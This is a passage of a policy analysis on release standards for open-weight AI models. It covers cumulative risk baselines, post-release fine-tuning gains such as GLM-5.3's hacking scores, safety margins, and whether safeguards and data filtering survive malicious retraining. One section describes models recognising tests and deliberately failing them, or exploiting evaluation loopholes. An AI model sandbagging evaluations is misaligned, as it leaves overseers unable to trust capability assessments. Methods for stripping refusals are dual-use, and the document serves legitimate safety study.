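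Williams and colleagues cite a similar principle in European transport regulation, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If regulators apply this strictly, risk can stay level or fall, but if they allow each new model to be slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, risk can rise with each release.

Yet each developer in the example has done the sum correctly. The tenth release adds only five points, and withholding it would leave the other 45 in place. This is a good argument about a single release, but a standard applies to all ten, so it permits the full fifty points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Companies with hosted models could do that by tightening their safeguards together. Nobody can tighten the safeguards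 on ten sets of published weights, so only better defences outside the models would reduce the risk.

One response is a cumulative review, which adds up the increases and pauses further releases at a set total until people have assessed the combined increase. With a limit of 15 points, releases in the example would stop after the third. Developers could still compare each new model with current ones, which they find relatively easy, but somebody would have to track the total across companies, because ten companies could each publish one model without any of them adding more than five points. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up is especially plausible when no regulator or other body monitors the total. A government testing centre could monitor it for open models, since it can download them all.

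Another approach is to compare every model with what people could do at a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards. In the example, a six-point tolerance measured from the original 10% would block the second release, so developers would probably want a larger tolerance. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful company if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

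The third reply is an absolute ceiling, such as a rule against publishing any model that scores above 40%. In the example, this would stop the seventh release. On a single test, a ceiling of 40% is the same as a tolerance of 30 points above a fixed baseline of 10%. The two differ when people try to measure real harm instead of a score. They can measure harm against a fixed baseline by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the older tools. A ceiling on harm requires an estimate of the total risk, which Williams and colleagues consider difficult because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them.

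A ceiling and a fixed baseline both cause problems once one developer ignores them. If somebody publishes a model that scores 55%, a 40% ceiling would stop a careful developer from publishing one that scores 45%, even though attackers can already download the stronger model. An automatic exception would bring back the moving baseline, and the least careful developer would set it. It would be better to decide on exceptions publicly, one model at a time, and to require the developer to show that its model is only a substitute for the stronger one, meaning that it is no cheaper to run, no easier to use, and no extra help when the two are combined.

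Developers can also require a model both to stay below a capability ceiling and to pass a comparison with models already available, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines described only a comparison for Inkling. A comparison alone was reasonable for a model well behind GLM-5.2, but it would not be enough for one that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro.

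## Whether a test can anticipate later fine-tuning

A capability ceiling and a comparison with existing models both rely on scores from a particular day. If a model scores 24% in a developer's June test, against a ceiling of 40%, the developer has learned that its own staff could get 24% with the methods available in June. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can work on them for years, with data, software and computers that nobody had in June.

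Let *A*(*t*) be the best score that anyone could get from the weights at time *t*. People keep the methods they already have, so *A* can rise but not fall. A test on release day gives a score *S* that, measurement error aside, is no higher than *A*(0). The model stays below a threshold *T* only if

$$S \le A(0) \le A(t) < T$$

for as long as anyone has a use for the weights. A score above *T* is therefore enough to rule out publishing. A score below *T* is not enough to justify it, because the developer also needs to know how far *A* will rise, and the test did not measure that.

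Tse and colleagues want developers to retest whenever they change a model's training data, post-training methods or tools. A developer can do that for its own versions, but it may never hear about versions other people make.

### Removing safeguards and adding ability

Testers can account for the removal of safeguards fairly well, because they can assume it has happened without predicting how. In their case study, Dombrowski and colleagues estimated a model's effective dangerous ability by multiplying how often it answers dangerous questions by how well it does on harmless questions that call for related knowledge. A model that answers 10% of dangerous questions and scores 60% on the harmless ones gets 6%. Removing its refusals can raise the 10% to 100% at most, so the product cannot exceed 60%, whatever method the attacker uses. They admit that this is only a proxy, since a model may be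 worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

But further training can also raise the 60%, and nobody knows the limit in advance. How far it rises depends on things that may not exist at the time of the test: a good collection of practice problems, a better training algorithm, new tools for the model to use, or enough cheap computing power. Casper and colleagues report that small amounts of fine-tuning and longer reasoning have taken models well beyond their advertised abilities, and that researchers do not understand these "capability overhangs" well for open-weight models. It is also unclear which modifications a worst-case test should include.

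Malicious fine-tuning covers only the part of this that a developer's own team can add now.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai provided an unusually clear example in the summer of 2026. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share a base model, meaning the model as it stands before post-training, and that "every gain comes from post-training". These are some of the scores it gives:

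| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Write an input that triggers a known bug | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into increasingly serious attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Exploit flaws in applications, V8 and the Linux kernel | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 of 869 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | The same | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |
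| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete command-line work | 4.6% | 28.3% |

An accurate test of GLM-5.2 in June would have found a score of about 24% on ExploitBench. Two months later, the same base model with different post-training scored 54%, close to the 57% of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

Z.ai says it used more training environments, more varied tasks and more compute, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects. An environment is a simulated workspace in which the model attempts a task and earns a reward if it succeeds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's verdicts only if the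 grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Later gains will be harder to forecast because the supply of training environments will grow as agents get better at making them.

Z.ai did not foresee the result either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The model improved most at exploiting flaws, which according to DeepLearning.AI went beyond what the designers had aimed for. If the training's designers could not predict its effect, an outside evaluator with only GLM-5.2's June scores would have had little chance of doing so.

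Z.ai produced most of these numbers itself. The card's notes on the cyber tests give the settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, whose ExploitBench score was 21.4% in another measurement. Differences in setup could therefore explain a few points, but hardly thirty. GLM-5.3 also beat GLM-5.2 in outside tests. It scored seven points higher, at 60, on Artificial Analysis' general index, and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it ranked higher on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test run by another company.

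The scores are harder to relate to real attacks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known bug, which is easier than finding a new one. The result also depends heavily on how much the model is told about the bug beforehand. The older GPT-4.1 solved 3% of tasks with the least information and 17% with the most. ExploitBench awards partial credit for 16 capabilities on the way to a complete attack, so GLM-5.3's score of 54% does not mean it can fully exploit half the flaws. Z.ai lists Kimi K3 at 32%, but when the US and UK testing institutes ran the benchmark, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, which is the most serious outcome.

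### What outsiders could have done with GLM-5.2

The GLM scores show how much more ability was available from a base model that Z.ai had already post-trained extensively. This makes OpenAI's cyber result for gpt-oss look less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues suggested that their fine-tuning barely raised the model's hacking scores because its earlier training had left little to gain. GLM-5.2 had also had a lot of training, but the ExploitBench score still more than doubled from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The example does not show that an attacker could have turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, because Z.ai did the training with its own staff, environments and computers, and could have done so without publishing GLM-5.2.

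Outsiders may not have had the starting point that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. DeepLearning.AI describes the model as a fine-tuned GLM-5.2, in which case the starting point had been public since June. But the model card says only that the two share a base, so Z.ai could also have started from an unpublished checkpoint saved before post-training. The company's repository for the series, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, offers the finished models for download but lists no separate base checkpoint. If Z.ai did use one, an outsider would have had to start from the finished GLM-5.2 and might have got a somewhat different result.

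Some of the other things needed for fine-tuning were public. The repository recommends fine-tuning the models with slime, the reinforcement learning software that Z.ai itself uses, and *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes the training method behind the series. An outsider would still have had to find the computing power and build the environments.

At least one outside company has trained an open model on this scale. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's estimate that Moonshot's original training made up roughly 25% of the total compute. By that estimate, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot. Under EU guidelines, a modifier becomes responsible as a provider at one-third of the original compute,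 so Cursor used roughly nine times the threshold. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which was built on the same checkpoint.

Cursor trained Composer 2 to program better, not to build weapons, but its results suggest that testers can't fully predict the effects of later training by giving today's model hundreds of attempts at each task. That method would reveal most of the effects if training only taught a model to do reliably what it can already do occasionally. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reinforcement learning improved both the average result and the best of several attempts, which suggests that the model learned new ways to solve problems. Repeated attempts are still worth making, but they would have missed some of that gain.

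### Earlier estimates of the gains

Researchers were measuring this problem well before GLM-5.3. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements of very different kinds by converting each into training compute. Suppose somebody trains a model with compute *C* and then improves it, for example by teaching it to use a search engine. If an unimproved model would need compute *C′* to do as well, the compute-equivalent gain is

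$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Most of the surveyed improvements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute. The fine-tuning cost about 0.1% as much as Toolformer's original training. In another case, a second model picked the best of 100 answers to each mathematical problem. This improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but made the system about 200 times as expensive to run.

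The paper reports no new experiments. It relies on published results, and the researchers who produced them may have picked the tests that made their methods look best. Most of the gains applied only to particular kinds of task. The paper predicts that combining improvements would bring less than the product of their separate gains, and it leaves open whether the total has a ceiling.

In the 2023 survey, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Cursor's training cost about three times as much as the original. The 2023 figures may therefore understate how much a determined company can now improve a model, though gains on Cursor's scale cost far more than the fine-tuning in the survey typically did.

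### Adding a safety margin

The obvious reply to the objection is to leave room for later improvement. A developer chooses a margin *m* and publishes only if

$$S + m < T$$

Davidson and colleagues recommended something similar, which they called a safety buffer. They cited Anthropic, which in 2023 built the buffer into its scoring. The company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

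Under a hypothetical rule, nobody may publish a model that can reach 50% on ExploitBench. The table shows how this rule would apply to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, using Z.ai's scores.

| Margin | Score must be below | GLM-5.2 (24.4%) | Kimi K3 (32.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40% | Publish | Publish |
| 20 points | 30% | Publish | Withhold |
| 30 points | 20% | Withhold | Withhold |
| 45 points | 5% | Withhold | Withhold |

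With a 10-point margin, GLM-5.2 has an adjusted score of 34.4% and passes easily. Two months later, its base model reaches 54.4%, which is over the limit. A 30-point margin would have stopped the release, as would any margin of at least 25.6 points, but that minimum is easy to pick in August, when the later result is already known.

The margin, like the threshold, has to be fixed before the developer sees the score. Someone who knows the model scored 24.4% also knows that a 25-point margin will allow the model's release and a 26-point margin will not. The rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is good evidence for a wider margin on the next model.

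A developer can also use a smaller margin if it tests harder. If malicious fine-tuning during testing had raised GLM-5.2's score to 42%, a 10-point margin would have been enough to block its release. The margin would then have had to cover only later progress, and not also whatever the testers hadn't tried.

### How wide the margin should be

Companies have said little about how they choose a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for how its capability assessments account for later improvements. The framework mentioned a safety buffer, but the reviewers wanted to know which improvements the buffer covered and how the company had forecast them.

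A developer could estimate a margin from past gains. On CyberGym, Z.ai's models scored 23.5% (GLM-4.7), 43.2% (GLM-5), 68.7% (GLM-5.1) and 77.2% (GLM-5.2). The first rise came with a new generation of base model, so it is a poor guide to post-training. The latest rise was 8.5 points, which might have led a developer in June to choose a 10-point margin. That would have covered the next CyberGym rise, of 7.3 points, but the same margin would have been 20 points too small for ExploitBench.

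Gains in percentage points are hard to compare, partly because the same gain means different things at different starting scores. A model that scores 77%, for example, cannot gain 30 points. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no such ceiling. GLM-5.3's odds were 1.6 times GLM-5.2's on CyberGym, 3.7 times on ExploitBench and 8 times on Terminal-Bench 3.0. (ExploitBench gives partial credit, so its "odds" are only a convenient scale.) These factors still differ fivefold, so each dangerous ability needs its own margin.

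A longer record would help, but only slowly. If the gains for successive models were random draws from the same unchanging distribution, the chance that the next one would exceed the largest of *n* earlier gains would be 1/(*n* + 1). A developer would need records for 19 models to reduce that chance to 5%. The distribution is unlikely to stay the same, because training methods keep improving and budgets keep growing, so even the largest past gain may be too low an estimate of the next one.

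Another approach is to convert a compute-equivalent gain into points on a test. In one comparison that Davidson and colleagues used, about ten times as much training compute corresponded to a score 15 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a fivefold gain would add 15 × log₁₀ 5, or about 10 points, and a twentyfold gain about 20. The conversion is rough, and the same assumption produced some gains that Davidson and colleagues thought implausibly large. A developer would also have to work out the relationship between compute and score separately for each test.

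All these methods leave a good deal to judgement. Tse and colleagues call for a more cautious margin for open weights. Davidson and colleagues thought a developer might manage with a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used the model and stopped dangerous improvements, which an open-weight developer cannot do.

But a wide safety margin can also keep useful models from being published. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 45 points, a developer can publish only models that score below 5%, and with a margin of 50 points it can publish nothing. A developer that expects fine-tuning to raise the odds eightfold could publish only models that score below 11%. A 30-point margin would have kept the weights of GLM-5.2 private, and Hugging Face used that Chinese model to investigate its break-in.

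If nobody can defend a margin narrow enough for useful models to pass, the developer is in effect banning the publication of strong models in that area. That may be the right policy for biological weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic. A developer that wants such a ban should announce it, because using a test that every useful model fails makes a policy decision look like a test result.

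### Models that recognise tests

A margin is also reliable only if the test score was close to what the model could do at the time. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Recognizing a test can make a model look safer than it is, and exploiting loopholes can make it look more capable.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability might deliberately do badly. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks but recognises 70% of them as tests, regardless of difficulty, and fails those on purpose. Its measured score is 0.40 × (1 − 0.70), or 12%. If the score plus a margin of 20 points must stay below a threshold of 45%, the model passes with 32%, although its true score plus the margin is 60%. A margin based on past training gains would not allow for this, because the model already had the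 ability behind the missing 28 points when it was tested.

Fine-tuning can help testers detect deliberate failure. Training that rewards success on hacking tasks also discourages failing them on purpose, so a sharp rise in scores after very little training would suggest that the model had been holding back. Testers can also disguise some tasks as ordinary work and compare the scores. Neither method is conclusive, because a model might recognise the disguise or keep failing the tasks that matter most. Z.ai's training can explain GLM-5.3's gains without assuming that the model had failed deliberately.

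Loopholes, by contrast, inflate scores. Z.ai removed the version history from CyberGym's tasks and restricted internet access so that the model could not cheat. In trials by ExploitBench's developers, models gained between 36% and 83% of their capabilities through the flaw the task intended, depending on the model, and the rest through other bugs. A model that uses another bug has still got in, but its score is then a poor measure of whether it can exploit a particular flaw, which also makes a margin in points applied to that score less meaningful.

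### Whether few actors can do the training

Defenders of open release can answer that training like Z.ai's or Cursor's is far beyond most attackers' means. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the full GLM-5.3 file at about 1.5 terabytes, and even the most compressed version, which loses a good deal of quality, at 217 gigabytes. Training a model generally takes much more memory than running it. Cornelißen adds that anyone who could afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, though a hosting company can refuse requests and close accounts.

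Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. Only the last two groups could attempt large-scale post-training. But as with removing safeguards, one of them can do the work and post the result.

Z.ai did this when it published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, after a two-week delay. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Nobody who wanted the stronger model had to repeat Z.ai's training. Such models are also becoming easier to run. Software described by noze runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed, though this makes it slower.

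The relevant risk is therefore that at least one capable team adds a dangerous ability and releases the weights. With 20 such teams, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so in a year, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each team's chance is 0.5%, the combined chance is about 10%. The lower figure may be more realistic, since a company that spends millions on training usually wants to sell the result, and a criminal group or government may prefer to keep it secret. Whoever made a secret version could still do serious harm with it.

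High costs therefore justify a narrower margin for dangers that need many attackers, such as widespread fraud, but are less reassuring for dangers that need only one competent group.

### Whether equal models will arrive anyway

The other common reply is that any added danger is temporary. Lambert says of the spread of hacking ability, "If not GLM-5.3, then another model." He thinks no single company can handle the problem, and wants governments or industry coalitions to prepare the world's software for it. The timing partly supports him, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* argues for a lag of a few months behind closed models, the same gap that AISI found.

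If somebody had brought GLM-5.2 up to GLM-5.3's level by mid-August, and an unrelated open model had reached that level in mid-December, the danger would have begun four months earlier because of the modified model. That limits the added harm, but four months can be most of the time that hospitals and software companies have to repair their systems. Damage done in those months could also outlast them, and a biological attack would need to succeed only once.

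The reply also assumes that the new model will be equally available. An attacker can do less with a closed model that has working safeguards than with downloaded weights. In areas such as biology, other developers may leave dangerous material out of their training data, in which case an equally capable open model may not arrive for a long time.

Even when an unmodified model does reach 54%, people can fine-tune it too. The training that lifted GLM-5.2's base model from 24% to 54% might lift a model that starts at 54% considerably higher. The best modified model will therefore tend to stay ahead of the best unmodified one. If a developer waits for other models to catch up with today's weights, people will by then have better weights to modify.

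Later fine-tuning can change how models compare. OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that, as Wallace and colleagues state, had received no malicious fine-tuning. This was a cautious way to judge how much gpt-oss added to what other models could already do, because it understated what an attacker could have done with those models. But it could not show which model would improve most with further training. On Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.2 trailed Kimi K3 on ExploitBench by almost eight points, so a developer comparing the two would have judged GLM-5.2 safer to publish. With more post-training, GLM-5.2's base model beat Kimi K3's score by 22 points.

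## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer could rely more on its release-day scores if later training did little to change them. Suppose a safeguard keeps a published model from helping with biological weapons even after someone retrains the model. A score from June will then still be roughly right in December, and the developer can use a narrower safety margin. If a few dollars' worth of training removes the safeguard, the developer should have tested the model without it.

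Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard, or restore a removed ability, by changing the weights. Researchers usually measure it in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after a batch of examples, or in tokens, the word fragments that make up training text. In a survey of 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can only increase the effort required, so the useful question is how much effort it takes to undo a given safeguard.

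### Trained refusals

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves it with the knowledge it would need to answer them. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss lost nearly all its refusals but kept its general ability, and other open models seem no more resistant to retraining. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied.

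An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, a tester could count an attack that made a model agree to everything but left it too damaged to be useful. Even so, the most effective attack on each of the 21 models raised its score above 0.74.

Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets can also weaken refusals unintentionally, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes may damage the safeguards without noticing.

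### Making harmful retraining harder

Researchers have proposed dozens of sturdier defences that a developer can add after a model has acquired its knowledge. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes a harmful subject and preserves it on other subjects. Unlearning methods aim to remove the harmful knowledge itself. One, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of a dangerous subject towards a random one. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make them less effective.

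Developers of these safeguards have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues note that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for only several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

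Casper and colleagues cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Qi, Wei and colleagues, as evidence that methods designed to resist tampering still failed, and that a defence could withstand some attacks but collapse under others. Models with longer-lasting defences tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. Little had changed by 2026. *TamperBench* included five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had specially hardened, one of them with TAR, and all five ended above 0.74, like the other models.

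Unlearning probably fails because it hides knowledge without deleting it. Tse and colleagues report that very little further training has been enough to restore supposedly removed knowledge. A model that had really lost the knowledge would have to learn it again, which should take much longer.

### What a durability test has to vary

Many of these defences looked durable because their inventors tested them narrowly. Hossain and colleagues checked the original evaluations of four well-known defences, including TAR and a form of circuit breaking, against six common measures of safety and general ability. No safety measure appeared in more than one of the four evaluations, so the results could not show which defence was best.

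The choice of training settings matters just as much. Suppose 5% of the possible combinations of settings defeat a defence. A researcher who tries one combination at random will probably report that the defence holds. Somebody who tries 40 has an 87% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). An attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying indefinitely.

A sound test therefore has to vary the fine-tuning settings, the length of training and the data. Casper and colleagues cite several recent studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning data strongly affected whether an attack worked. Length matters because a defence can hold for as long as its inventor tested it, then fail with more training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why this happens. Testers also need to combine attacks and to try other ways of changing the weights, which researchers have studied much less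 than fine-tuning. They should check the model's general ability after each attack, and at least some testers should have no stake in the defence.

Testers cannot try every attack, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know which attacks are redundant. A developer whose safeguard passes can say only that it survived the attacks tried, and should publish what kinds of attacks those were and how much effort went into them.

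### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers can filter text about a dangerous subject out of the data before training a model, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and the others on versions without the material they had identified as related to biological threats.

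The filter had two stages. A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. This step flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, while a weaker one used the classifier for the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

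O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team saw no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge.

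The team then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, an easier test that circuit breaking failed, also did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

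Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How serious this is depends on what the model adds to the documents. The team observes that somebody who can find the right paper could simply read it. But a model that can read and combine hundreds of papers may help a novice much more than a search engine does. A model with no grounding in biology might also search for the wrong things, since human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

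The method also seems to work only for knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, found in only a small share of its training text, but needs no special facts to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not very much, about 0.06% of what they used to train each model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues say the data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Their attack used a ready-made dataset, whose creators had spent over $200,000 on it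 and the tests that go with it. An attacker starting from nothing might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help.

### How filtering changes with scale

The 2026 studies used models with at most 5 billion parameters, smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but trained them in a range of sizes, so they can show whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow.

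By one measure, filtering training data has a much stronger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. Removing only individual medical words and phrases left it about as good as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, up to 5 billion parameters.

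The factor of 7,000 describes how little a model has learned. Teaching the model later takes far less training than that factor might suggest. Rathi and Radford found that overcoming their best filter took about 13 times as much retraining as overcoming RMU, but that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training.

Maiwald and colleagues found a different trend in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the removed data. Larger models needed more retraining, both in absolute terms and proportionally, but even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80 in computing time. Earlier work on Evo 2 had already shown that fine-tuning can improve a filtered biological model. Maiwald and colleagues also trained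 unfiltered versions for comparison, which let them show that fine-tuning restored almost all the lost ability.

Developers can reinforce a data filter during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this took 20 times as much retraining to undo as filtering alone. The advantage was only 3 times in their smallest model and grew with model size. The model lost little general ability, although it became somewhat worse at biology.

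| Study | Largest model | Material left out | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Research on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and a programming language | 0.5 million tokens restored little in the largest models |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | About 1.4 billion tokens or fewer restored nearly everything |
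| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical text | About 13 times as many tokens as after RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical text | 0.1 million tokens with filtering alone, 2.1 million with suppression |

The token counts in the table differ by factors of thousands, and only part of the difference can come from the filters. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. These measures can give different results. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than models that were only filtered, well after they had caught up at predicting papers. A developer that reports how many tokens its filter resisted therefore has to say what counted as recovery.

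These results don't settle what would happen with a frontier model. If a model a hundred times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' needed the same number of tokens, the computing would cost about a hundred times as much, or somewhat under $10,000. It might need many more tokens, as the protein results suggest, or fewer, because large models learn quickly. OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss, the one well-documented attempt on a strong open model, seems to have achieved little. Casper and colleagues think the result may depend on how a developer filters, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to check.

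### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Biology suits filtering because a model can be useful for most purposes without knowing much about dangerous viruses. Hacking is much closer to ordinary programming. Repairing a memory error in a browser takes much the same understanding as exploiting it, so a developer that removed everything relevant to hacking would be left with a poor coding model. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering.

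The best evidence so far comes from Roland and colleagues, who included cybersecurity among their subjects. They removed security research papers from the training data, kept general programming code, and measured how well the model predicted security papers. Filtering worked by that measure. But they did not test how well the model found flaws in code, which a model can do well even if it predicts security papers badly.

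Labelling is another difficulty. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, so that half of the unwanted text remained, the filtered model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. Millions of programming documents mention security in passing, so a cyber filter would have to either miss a lot of security material or discard a lot of programming material.

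Roland and colleagues' own method is less affected by missing labels. It steers what a model learns about each subject into a separate module, which the developer can delete from the published weights but keep in a version for trusted users. With half the labels missing, the figure fell from 85% to 60%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports similar tolerance of labelling mistakes for a related technique. Removable modules could suit a company that wants to give defenders a stronger hosted version of the model it publishes. However, Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible where the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

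Scarcity of data may protect a biology filter, but it doesn't protect a cybersecurity filter. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a security assistant, extracted 11.7 billion tokens of cybersecurity text from a public web collection, nearly 40 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. *MiST* (2026) generated further training material from public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack techniques. Both projects were meant to help defenders, but anyone could teach a filtered model from the same sources.

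A model can also learn through practice what a filter removed from its training documents. GLM-5.3 became much better at exploiting flaws by attempting tasks in simulated workspaces, and filtering documents would not have prevented that. An agent can look up a technique while it works, and filtering failed in that situation even for biology. A narrow filter, such as one that removes working attack code, might still make an unmodified model less helpful to a novice, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a skilled team.

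### What a release standard can credit

In a worst-case estimate, a standard should give no credit for trained refusals or any existing post-training defence. A new defence could earn credit if it withstood attacks by outsiders as wide-ranging as those of Hossain and colleagues, but the developer should have to show this before release because such claims have a poor record.

A data filter deserves more credit, and the fairest way to give it is through the test score. The developer fine-tunes the filtered model on the kind of material the filter removed, gives it documents to read, and compares its score with the limit. Suppose a filtered model scores 15% on a test of hazardous biology, 38% after fine-tuning, and 44% when it can also look things up. The developer should use the 44%. Raising the limit because the data was filtered would credit the filter twice, since the score already reflects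 it.

A filter might also justify a narrower margin for later improvement, but only where the missing material is hard to get. As Tse and colleagues say, a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, but a user can still teach it to the model, and how hard that is depends mostly on the data. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could keep a filter effective for longer. However, most of the sequences they used are already public, and any such protection ends once somebody posts a good training set or a retrained model.

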